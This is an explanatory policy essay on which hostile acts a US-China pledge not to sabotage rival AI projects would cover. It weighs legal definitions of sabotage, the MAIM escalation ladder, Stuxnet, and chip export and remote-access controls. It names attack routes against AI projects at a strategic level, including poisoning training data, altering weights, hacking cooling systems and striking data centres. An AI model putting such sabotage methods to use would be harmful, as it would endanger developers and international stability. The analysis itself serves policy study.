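# Which Hostile Acts a Pledge Not to Sabotage Rival AI Would Cover: Export Controls, Espionage and Sabotage

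## What a no-sabotage pledge is and why its scope is disputed

A no-sabotage pledge is a state's public promise not to sabotage other states' artificial intelligence (AI) projects. One government could make the promise alone, or two rivals could make it in parallel. The obvious candidates are the United States and China, which build the world's most advanced AI systems and compete openly over them. No government is publicly known to have made or formally proposed such a pledge.

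Disputes over the pledge's scope come mostly from the word "sabotage". Hardly anyone would dispute that blowing up a data centre counts, but people disagree about stealing a rival's software, setting up hidden access to its network for later use, and refusing to sell it chips. A working definition of sabotage is deliberately impairing something a rival already has, without its consent. A government could adopt this definition or a narrower or broader one, and its choice would affect which acts its pledge rules out.

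### Why states might attack one another's AI projects

A pledge not to sabotage rival AI makes sense only if someone expects sabotage. Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of a data-labelling company) expect it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that built and controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, while a state that built it and lost control would endanger them all. Rivals have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the three claim that they could do so fairly easily, by means ranging from covert hacking to missile strikes. Any government tempted to race for dominance should therefore expect others to disable its project before it finishes, which should deter it from trying. They call this standoff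 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hold that it already describes the position of the AI powers.

Someone who finds that prospect alarming has a reason to want sabotage ruled out. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of training a large model is hard to predict even without interference, which helps an attacker hide sabotage. It also means that a developer whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may suspect a rival, and its government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. A pledge might reduce that suspicion. According to the logic of MAIM, though, a pledge would change nothing unless rivals believed it, and if they did, it would remove the threat that was supposed to restrain them. A defender of the pledge has to argue that the threat would restrain nobody, or that it does so at too great a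 risk of war.

### What a rival can reach

A frontier AI project, which aims to build the most capable models of its day, has a few parts that an outsider could reach. The developer processes a very large body of data on many thousands of specialised chips to produce a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A rival government can withhold some of these parts, copy others, and damage nearly all of them.

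The physical parts are the chips, the data centres and the power supply. A government can withhold chips by refusing export licences, a thief can copy their designs, and a saboteur can tamper with them at the factory or make them fail more often in use. A government can also bar foreigners from renting computing power in a data centre, the building that houses and cools the chips. A spy can copy the data centre's plans, and an attacker can disable the cooling or destroy the building. The power supply offers little worth copying, but a supplier can withhold fuel or generating equipment, and an attacker can hit the power plant.

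The rest of the project consists of information and people. An owner can refuse to license training data, and an intruder can copy it or poison it by adding corrupted material so that the finished model performs badly. A thief can copy model weights and leave the originals intact, while someone with deeper access can alter or erase them. A government can also block foreign access to a model altogether. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models, and later lifted the order for one of them. A state can refuse visas to staff or forbid them to work abroad, a competitor can hire them for what they know, and an intelligence service can bribe or blackmail them into doing damage from inside.

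Export controls deny a laboratory chips it never had, and espionage can copy its weights while leaving it the originals. Causing its cooling system to fail during a training run takes away something it was using. Only this last act clearly fits the working definition of sabotage. But any of the three can set a project back against its rivals, and a targeted government may care more about the setback than about how it was caused.

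### A promise with nothing behind it but its words

A declaratory pledge is a public statement of government policy. China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first is a long-standing example. Such a pledge creates no treaty obligations, no inspections and no body to settle disputes about its meaning. Other states can judge the government's conduct only against the words it chose, so any ambiguity in the wording remains until somebody acts.

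Two governments can also make parallel declaratory pledges. At a meeting in November 2024, Joe Biden, then US president, and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping each declared that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, stress that the two men concluded no formal agreement and that neither made his own restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that understandings on AI might take the same form.

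MacCarthy and Schonander credit the name of this approach, "AI safety in parallel", to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) describes an approach in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. He thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now. He also considers trust between the two powers unrealistic and argues that his approach doesn't require it.

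A no-sabotage pledge fits this pattern less well than the nuclear statements did. A state that keeps humans in control of its own missiles protects itself from its own machines, and would want to do so even if its rival did not. Renouncing sabotage, however, means giving up a weapon against someone else. A state may have selfish reasons to do that, such as fear of retaliation or of setting a precedent, but most of them depend on what the rival does in return. The nuclear statements also concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas "sabotage" covers many kinds of acts and has no agreed boundary.

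R Street's *AI Dialogue with China*, a think-tank commentary published shortly before the US and Chinese leaders met in May 2026, gives two reasons to doubt that a treaty would do better. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the main naval powers limited their battleship tonnage. Japan withdrew in 1934 and built without restriction, after the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. R Street concludes that formal limits favour the party that defects when violations are hard to detect, and that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI without signing any agreement.

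Part of that objection does not apply to a no-sabotage pledge, which would not limit what either country may build. The part about detection applies more strongly, because a battleship is visible while skilled covert sabotage looks like a software fault. A government could break its pledge without being accused, or be accused despite keeping it. Precise wording solves neither problem, but without it the two sides could not agree that a breach had occurred even when the facts were clear.

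### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have been talking about AI on and off for some years. A meeting in Geneva in May 2024 went poorly. By MacCarthy and Schonander's account, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion veered into political and trade concerns. Donald Trump and Xi revived the effort in Beijing in May 2026 by agreeing to open an intergovernmental dialogue. China's commerce ministry says the first session took place shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington that September, and according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), it was part of the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations. That setting matters for the scope of any pledge because it means AI safety is discussed alongside tariffs.

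The most concrete result to date came from Xi's visit, when both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a further round of dialogue in November, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, but the Chinese state news agency Xinhua still called it artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026), its bulletin on the agreement.

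Some people on the Chinese side see the need for definitions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November round by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, drew on a person involved in the Chinese negotiations. It listed a shared definition of "major risk" as the first practical step, because later coordination would be impossible without one. The next step was to agree rules on which incidents governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what consequences they face if they fail to do so. American officials seem less interested in such rules. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech on 10 November in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent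 described more modest aims. He wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstanding, and let the two sides compare how they test advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and their governments described the outcome differently. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he gave a narrower version, that no *major* military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That wording covers civilian as well as military AI, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's request, whereas Bessent described an agreement between the leaders.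 Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. If the two governments can differ this much over human control, a principle neither opposes, they could differ much more over sabotage.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, described it on 24 November as still due that month. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

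Sabotage does not appear in the reported outcomes of the Washington or Shenzhen meetings, in Bessent's account of the dialogue's purpose, or in the Chinese preview of its agenda. The closest suggestion comes from Paul Triolo, an industry analyst quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, who thinks the two countries could agree on red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft, among other things. MacCarthy and Schonander think even that is more than the next phase of talks can achieve.

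### One sentence, two readings

Suppose Washington and Beijing sign a pledge that says only that neither country will sabotage the other's AI projects. A month later, the US Commerce Department refuses to license a shipment of chips to a Chinese AI company. Officials in Washington see a country declining to sell its own goods, which it was always free to do. Officials in Beijing regard American chip controls as part of a policy of containment, so they see a deliberate attempt to hold back Chinese AI, which they thought the pledge ruled out.

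The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent defended the restrictions in the same interview where he described the agreement on military AI. Keeping chip controls off the agenda would not settle whether they count as sabotage. MacCarthy and Schonander want the controls kept apart from talks on AI risk, and Sheehan says the dialogue must not become a place to bargain over them. That may well be good advice for getting talks started, but a pledge that came out of such talks would probably not mention chip controls, and each government could then read the omission in its own favour. With no court or inspector to turn to, they would be left arguing over whether refusing a licence is sabotage, which they could have settled before signing.

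## What makes an act sabotage

Washington and Beijing could draw on existing definitions of sabotage, though nobody wrote them for a pledge between governments. Criminal codes define sabotage, lawyers have argued for years about the related term "cyber attack", and writers on AI strategy often use "sabotage" but seldom define it. The definitions differ most on acts that stop a system from working without breaking it, and a state that wanted to delay a rival's AI project would probably choose such an act.

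### American and British criminal law

Chapter 105 of the US federal criminal code is titled "Sabotage", but the text of its main offences doesn't use the word. Section 2155, reproduced in Justia's *Destruction of national-defense materials, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities* (2019), applies to anyone who "willfully injures, destroys, contaminates or infects" any of these "with intent to injure, interfere with, or obstruct the national defense". Offenders face up to 20 years in prison, or longer if somebody dies. Section 2153, which GovInfo publishes in the official edition of the code, uses the same four verbs for acts during wartime or a declared national emergency. Under that section, the offender need not intend to obstruct anything, and "reason to believe" that the act may do so is enough.

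Section 2155 covers interference only as a motive. A foreign company that stops shipping parts to an American missile factory in order to delay production has a saboteur's motive, but it has not injured, destroyed, contaminated or infected anything. A hacker who slows the factory's computers for a week without damaging them is harder to classify. Congress added "contaminates or infects" in the 1950s, before computer viruses existed, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that malicious software "infects" a computer in the sense the statute intends.

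Counsel Stack's *Production of defective national-defense material, national-defense premises, or national-defense utilities* covers section 2156, which also makes it a crime to produce defence material "in a defective manner" with the same intent. This needed a separate provision because a shell that is deliberately made faulty was never sound, so nobody has damaged it. A pledge that copied only section 2155 would leave the same gap for chips that a factory builds to fail.

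Until 2023 British law had no offence called sabotage, and prosecutors relied on laws against criminal damage and computer misuse. Section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023* created one. It applies when someone's conduct damages an asset and they intended the damage or were reckless about it. "Damage" covers destruction, alteration, contamination and interference, as well as "loss of or reduction in access or availability" and "loss of or reduction in function, utility or reliability". It can be permanent or temporary, and the asset can be intangible, such as an electronic system or information. A hacker who slows a factory's computers for a week has caused damage in this sense.

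The British offence of sabotage can extend to omissions, according to 25 Bedford Row, a London barristers' chambers. It repeats an example from the government's explanatory notes, in which a contractor at a nuclear energy company fails to carry out compulsory safety protocols and electrical power is lost. The contractor had a duty to act. An engineer with no connection to the plant might have prevented the same blackout by volunteering, but would not normally be called a saboteur for failing to do so.

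If two governments copied the British list into a pledge, it might cover more than they intended. A foreign company that stops servicing a laboratory's chips makes them less reliable, and a cloud provider that closes the laboratory's account reduces its access. The list's breadth does less harm in a British court, where the prosecutor has more to prove. *Part 1 Espionage, sabotage and persons acting for foreign powers*, which contains section 12 of the Act, also requires a link to a foreign power and a purpose that the accused knew, or ought to have known, "is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom". Neither condition would narrow a pledge between rivals, because a government would be behind every disputed act and the other government would regard the purpose of nearly all of them as prejudicial to its interests.

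### When a computer stops but nothing breaks

International law has no general definition of sabotage. The nearest equivalent is the definition of a cyber attack in the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), which sets out how a group of lawyers convened by NATO's cyber-defence centre in Estonia thought existing law applied to cyber operations. Rule 92 defines a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to cause "injury or death to persons or damage or destruction to objects".

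The group disagreed about whether a computer that merely stops working has suffered damage. Most members thought it had if getting it running again required replacing a physical component. Some would also count cases in which the owner has to reinstall the operating system or essential data, and others thought any loss of usability was enough. Governments also disagree. France announced in 2019 that it treats an operation as an attack if the targeted system stops providing its service, even temporarily. Roy Schöndorf, then Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, said in 2020 that an operation is an attack only if physical damage is expected.

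The disagreement affects which intrusions into a data centre count as attacks. Suppose an intruder gets into the software that controls the cooling. If the chips overheat and burn out, everyone agrees that this is an attack. If they shut down safely and the operator has to reinstall the control software, France would call it an attack, Israel would not, and the Tallinn group would be divided. If the intruder instead erases the model weights, the machines still run perfectly. Most of the Tallinn group did not think data counts as an "object" under the law of war, so erasing the weights, though they are the most valuable thing in the building, might not count as an attack unless it also stopped some equipment from working.

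A pledge about AI can't sensibly leave out the permanent erasure of data. It is better to count such erasure as a destructive attack, along with physical damage to equipment or buildings, and to treat functional interference as a separate category. Functional interference makes a system work worse or stop without physically damaging it. Forcing a safe shutdown is therefore functional interference, while wiping a model's weights and their backups is a destructive attack.

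Another reason not to borrow "cyber attack" is that Rule 92 belongs to the law of armed conflict, where it helps settle what a military may target once fighting has begun, while a no-sabotage pledge is supposed to operate in peacetime. The peacetime question is usually whether an operation violates another state's sovereignty. The Tallinn lawyers agreed that causing physical damage on another state's territory would violate it and that causing loss of function could, but they reached no consensus on anything milder. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule of sovereignty for cyber operations. Two governments that promised to respect the existing law on cyber attacks would therefore bring this disagreement into their pledge.

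### The ladder of attacks in MAIM

AI strategists care less about what the law prohibits than about what might work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening each other's projects, and they arrange the available acts on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival is building and where the project is vulnerable. Stealing a plan of the cooling system or reading the engineers' messages counts as espionage. The project continues as before, but the spies now know what to target.

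The next step is covert sabotage, in which a planted or blackmailed insider tampers with training data, model weights or a chip factory, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. These acts all alter or degrade something, which copying the weights does not do. If covert methods prove too weak, a state can move to overt cyberattacks that disrupt the work by targeting cooling systems or nearby power plants.

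Physical attacks on data centres rank higher still, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states will probably not need them. Broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI, rank highest.

The ladder ranks acts from covert to overt and from light to heavy force, not by how much they set the rival back. Poisoned training data, on the covert rung, might ruin months of work, while an overt attack on a power plant might delay the laboratory by only an afternoon if its backup generators start. A government that renounced only the upper rungs would give up the acts most likely to start a war but could still do most of the damage.

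"Sabotage" also has two meanings in the same work. It is the name of one rung on the escalation ladder, but Hendrycks and colleagues also describe MAIM as a regime in which rivals answer a bid for dominance with "preventive sabotage", where the word must cover everything from corrupted data to missiles. The term is therefore of little use in a pledge without a list of acts. Under the narrower meaning, a government could promise not to commit sabotage and then bomb a data centre, though nobody would accept that reading.

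Refusing to sell chips is not a step on the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues favour chip export controls, but mainly to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They treat these controls as non-proliferation, similar to government restrictions on the uranium trade.

### Other strategists, other meanings

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario called Threat of Sabotage, which is much like MAIM. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. In their scenario, AI progress stays slow because countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and sometimes do, through "substantial actions to interfere with AI development". This phrase restricts the size of an act but not its kind, so taken literally it covers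 a large enough export ban but not a small act of arson. Barnett and Scher almost certainly don't mean it that way, since they list which methods countries might use as a question for further research.

Barnett and Scher think their scenario stays stable only if AI projects are secure enough to keep terrorists out, but not so secure that rival states can't see each other's progress and, if necessary, stop it. A country that could no longer see what its rival was doing might assume the worst. If they are right, a pledge that banned ordinary spying as well as sabotage could increase the danger, though the same argument counts against banning sabotage itself. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high and would rather find a way out of it. They suggest investigating, among other options, a mechanism for "credible non-aggression", which is roughly what a no-sabotage pledge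 would have to become.

Game theorists can work with even less of a definition of sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as two players heading for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks. It starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the outcome is a "mutual sabotage policy".

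The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out a game with the same structure as Root's in *Against racing to AGI*, to criticise the reasoning behind it. If neither side races to build AGI, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing scores higher whether the rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0), so both race and finish with 2 instead of 3. The uncooperative move in Root's game is sabotage instead of racing, but the arithmetic would be the same for either move or for an export ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that anyone who believes in racing has a reason to slow competitors down, and they don't distinguish there between refusing to help a competitor and wrecking its work.

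A government therefore can't learn from a prisoner's dilemma which acts to renounce. Root's abstract doesn't specify which acts count as sabotage. It does say that a later version of the game adds pre-emptive strikes as a separate factor, which makes the rivalry less stable. This suggests that sabotage means something short of open attack, but it is unclear whether it includes withholding chips. The answer matters to anyone using the model to argue for a pledge. If "sabotage" includes export controls, the cooperative outcome with the highest growth also requires the two countries to trade freely in chips, and a pledge against hacking alone would not achieve it.

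The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws the sharpest distinctions. Its report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, gives the US government separate recommendations on denying, intervening and stealing. It recommends that the government ensure American resources and technology do not help China's AI development, run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology in case China gets there first. Stokes uses "sabotage" for only part of this. In a passage that Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he describes a lagging state that might sabotage the leader's systems "either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". He discusses military strikes on data centres as a further option.

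Stokes therefore treats military strikes, such as a missile attack on a data centre, as a step beyond sabotage, while Hendrycks and colleagues include them in "preventive sabotage". Mazarr, writing for RAND in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further than Stokes and treats the threats on which MAIM depends as threats of preventive war. He offers mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative.

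### Stuxnet and five tests

Some acts are sabotage on any sensible definition. The best-known example in computing is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists and security researchers generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet.

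The plant's control system had no internet connection, so the worm travelled on USB sticks. It spread to many thousands of computers but did little on most of them, because it targeted a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers. When it found them, it drove the centrifuges' motors too fast, then slowed them almost to a stop, and hid the changes from the engineers. Centrifuges break down often enough in normal use that the failures could pass for poor workmanship. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 machines, more than a tenth of those at the plant. Security researchers identified the worm in 2010, after it had done most of its damage.

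One can ask five questions about Stuxnet and then about less obvious acts. Did it impair something the rival already had? Did it involve unauthorised entry? Did the people behind it intend harm? Could the victim undo its effects? Was it hidden? For Stuxnet, the answer to each is yes, except that Iran could undo only some of the effects. It installed new centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, but it could not recover the lost months.

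Unauthorised entry is a poor test of sabotage, even though courts already recognise it in trespass and hacking cases. It would cover a spy who enters without permission but may change nothing. It would also leave out someone who cuts the power line outside a data centre or floods its servers with traffic without getting in, and a blackmailed engineer who uses a valid password to corrupt a training run.

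An act must be intentional to count as sabotage, at least in the sense that accidents don't count. A ship that accidentally drags its anchor across an undersea cable may do more damage than a hacker, but that should not break a pledge. Intent doesn't distinguish between kinds of deliberate act, though, because a government can refuse to sell chips to a rival for the same reason it might destroy them. Governments also have mixed motives and describe them in whichever way suits their case, so if a pledge applied only when harm was the main purpose, an accused government could claim a different one.

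How fully a victim can undo an act varies, and often depends on money. A company can rebuild a bombed data centre in a couple of years, and can restore erased weights in an hour if it has a backup. But the victim can't recover lost time, and a single month might decide a race, so Britain's definition of damage is right to include temporary loss. Whether an act can be undone is more useful for deciding how serious a breach is and how the victim should respond than for deciding whether the act is sabotage.

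Secrecy is the weakest criterion for sabotage. Sabotage is usually covert, but a missile strike is open, and so is a power cut for which a government takes credit. Spying is hidden but damages nothing. Secrecy affects whether anyone can prove a breach, which matters for the pledge's credibility but should not decide which acts it covers.

The remaining test, impairment, draws most of the distinctions. It separates refusing to sell a rival a chip from wrecking one it already has, though the motive and result may be identical. It also separates copying a file from erasing it. One can check for impairment roughly by comparing what the rival had before the act with what it has afterwards. The other tests require evidence about a person's authority or state of mind, or depend on how good the victim's backups are.

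It also matches what governments are likely to accept. A state that promises not to break its rival's equipment gives up one kind of action against another country. This is a far smaller concession than promising not to withhold anything, which would mean giving up control over its own exports, visas and research. The argument's weakness is that the side with more to withhold gains more from the narrower promise. The United States can slow Chinese AI by withholding exports, visas or research, while a country without such leverage may be able to respond only by hacking.

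### Refusing, taking and breaking

The impairment test is only as clear as the phrase "something the rival already has". Of the cases below, the one that compares refusing to supply a part with breaking one is easy, and the others get progressively harder.

| Act | Impairs something the rival has? | Unauthorised entry? | Harm intended? | Can the rival undo it? | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
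| Refusing to sell a spare part | Not if the seller owes it nothing | No | Depends on the motive | Yes, if another seller exists | No |
| Breaking the part in use | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, with a replacement | Usually |
| Cancelling a licence for software in use | Disputed | No | Depends on the motive | Only with a substitute | No |
| Buying up the whole supply | No | No | Depends on the motive | When supply grows | Sometimes |
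| Stopping a ship that carries chips | Disputed | Yes, if the navy boards without consent | Usually | If the navy releases the cargo | No |

Suppose a pump in a laboratory's cooling system wears out, the only manufacturer refuses to sell another, and the training run stops. The run would also have stopped if an agent had broken the pump, but in that case the pump would still be working if the agent hadn't interfered. The laboratory would be no better off if the manufacturer didn't exist, and might never have had a pump at all.

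The comparison changes if the manufacturer has signed a maintenance contract. The laboratory then has a right to the part, and may have turned down other suppliers because of it. As in the British example of the negligent nuclear contractor, an omission does harm in the relevant sense when somebody was relying on a duty. A pledge could treat existing contracts as something a rival "has". Exporting governments would resist that, because they often impose controls after companies have signed contracts.

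Software is harder to classify because the buyer often doesn't own it. Suppose a laboratory designs its chips with a foreign program under a yearly licence. If the seller cancels the licence, the laboratory loses a working tool that day. Something close to this happened in May 2025, when the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China and Siemens cut off some Chinese customers. The government dropped the restriction in July.

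In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawal of Aid* (1993), the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan compares two people who withdraw protection they themselves provided. A boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger, grows tired and walks away, and the town floods. A worker seals a cracked pipe that is leaking poison, returns a year later and removes the seal, and people die. McMahan thinks the boy lets the townspeople die but the worker kills people, because the boy's protection needed his continuous effort, while the worker's was complete and continued without him.

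Applied to technology, this would make most cloud services resemble the boy's case. The provider has to keep the servers running, and when it stops, it withdraws help that was never complete. A chip that a laboratory has bought and installed is like the sealed pipe, so a seller that later disables it by remote command impairs it. A program that runs on the laboratory's own computers but contacts the seller once a month to confirm its licence fits neither case neatly, because it needs almost nothing from the seller except permission. There is a good case for treating a sudden cancellation of the licence as impairment, and a refusal to renew it at the end of the year as a denial measure, meaning a refusal to supply something that the rival wants. But a government that hoped to keep both options would object to this distinction, and McMahan's argument about individual killing can't settle what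 states owe one another.

Who cancels the licence also matters, even though the customer gets the same error message either way. The case for calling the act sabotage is much stronger if a foreign intelligence service hacks the seller and revokes the laboratory's licence, because it interferes with an arrangement that both parties wanted to continue. If the seller's government orders the cancellation, it is using its legal authority over a company in its own country.

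Buying up the whole supply is clearly not sabotage under the impairment test, though it looks more aggressive than refusing to sell. The buyer pays the asking price for chips that the rival does not have, and leaves the rival's existing chips alone. Britain and the United States did this during the Second World War, when they bought tungsten in Spain and Portugal largely to keep it from German arms factories, a practice they called preclusive buying. For much of the war, the British minister responsible for economic warfare also oversaw the Special Operations Executive, whose agents blew up railways and factories in occupied Europe. Both the buying and the attacks aimed to starve the German war economy, but only the attacks destroyed anything. A pledge that covered preclusive buying would need to prohibit acts because of their effects or motives, which would make it hard to exclude an ordinary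 company that orders more chips than it needs because it expects a shortage.

Under the impairment test, a less harmful act can also count as sabotage when a more harmful one does not. Suppose one government hacks a rival laboratory's cooling system and delays its work by two weeks, while another withholds a generation of chips and delays it by a year. Only the hacking is sabotage under the test, although the laboratory would rather have been hacked. The test is still defensible, because a rule against breaking things need not prohibit every serious harm, just as laws against theft do not prohibit ruinous competition. But this defense does not give the state denied chips a reason to sign the pledge.

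The test is also hard to apply to some other acts. Weight theft leaves the model intact but ends the owner's exclusive possession of it, and it is debatable whether a laboratory "has" exclusivity in the same sense that it has a server. Pre-positioned access, a hidden foothold in a network that an intruder keeps for later use, may impair nothing until someone uses it. A buyer of secretly defective chips never had good ones, which is why American law deals with defective production in a separate section. A drafter who wanted to cover any of these acts would have to name it.

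Suppose a cargo ship is carrying chips to the rival country. If the exporter's own government calls the ship back before it leaves territorial waters, this is hard to distinguish from a late export ban. If a foreign navy boards the ship on the high seas and takes chips that the laboratory has already paid for, it has used force to take somebody's property. In 1962 John F. Kennedy called the interception of ships bound for Cuba a "quarantine", partly because a blockade was traditionally an act of war. Between these extremes, the answer could depend on the contract of sale, which would be a strange way to decide what a promise between nuclear powers covers. Under some common shipping terms, the buyer bears the risk of loss once the goods are on board; under others, only when they arrive.

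The interception leaves the chips undamaged, so a pledge not to impair a rival's equipment might permit it. A pledge not to impair a rival's AI projects would more plausibly forbid it, because the project loses chips it was about to use. But a project also loses chips it was counting on for next year when a government refuses to license their export, and Beijing could cite the same wording to call that refusal sabotage.

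## Chip export controls and talent restrictions

Washington's controls on AI chips are the refusal to sell that Beijing would most likely have in mind. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Most of the rules keep new goods from reaching Chinese companies, but a few affect machines those companies already own or computers they already rent. These few are harder to describe as a simple refusal to sell.

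### How the American controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which exports need a licence based on the product, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. It judges a chip mainly by its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations the chip can perform each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The controls also cover many foreign products that depend on American technology, so Washington can stop a factory in Taiwan from making an advanced chip for a Chinese customer.

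The rules have loosened at times as well as tightened. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. The licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments to China to half the volume that goes to American customers, and require an independent laboratory to check every shipment before it leaves. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that the shipments had stopped by late November 2026.

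Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not import a chip could usually rent one, for example by signing a contract with a data centre in Malaysia and training its model over the internet. American export law covers goods, software and technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had generally treated renting out computing time as none of these. The rule it filed on 16 November, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips instead of the rental. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The bureau decides each application on its merits and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products.

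"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, would reach that threshold, and leading developers train on many thousands. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after buying its chips. Separately, exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026) that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

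Congress may go further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring cloud access directly under export law. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Senate was preparing in July to add three more bills to its annual defence policy bill. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip sales much as it can with arms sales. The Match Act would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act deals with chips that report their location. None of the four appears to have become law by early December. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the remote-access bill and the Match Act as forthcoming, and Tao reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress.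 Any bill that has not passed will lapse when that Congress begins in January 2027.

### How far the controls could hold China back

In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimate the effect of enforcing export controls. They compare the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In their loose scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese developers rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the US government enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has two outcomes for 2030, depending on whether China manages to expand its own chip production.

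| Scenario | US lead in computing power, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Very roughly, if American computing power doubled every year, a country with a seventeenth of it would be about four years behind in hardware, and a country with a fifth of it a little over two. On that assumption, strict enforcement would set China back a further 21 months in 2030 if its own factories did badly, but only about nine months if they did well.

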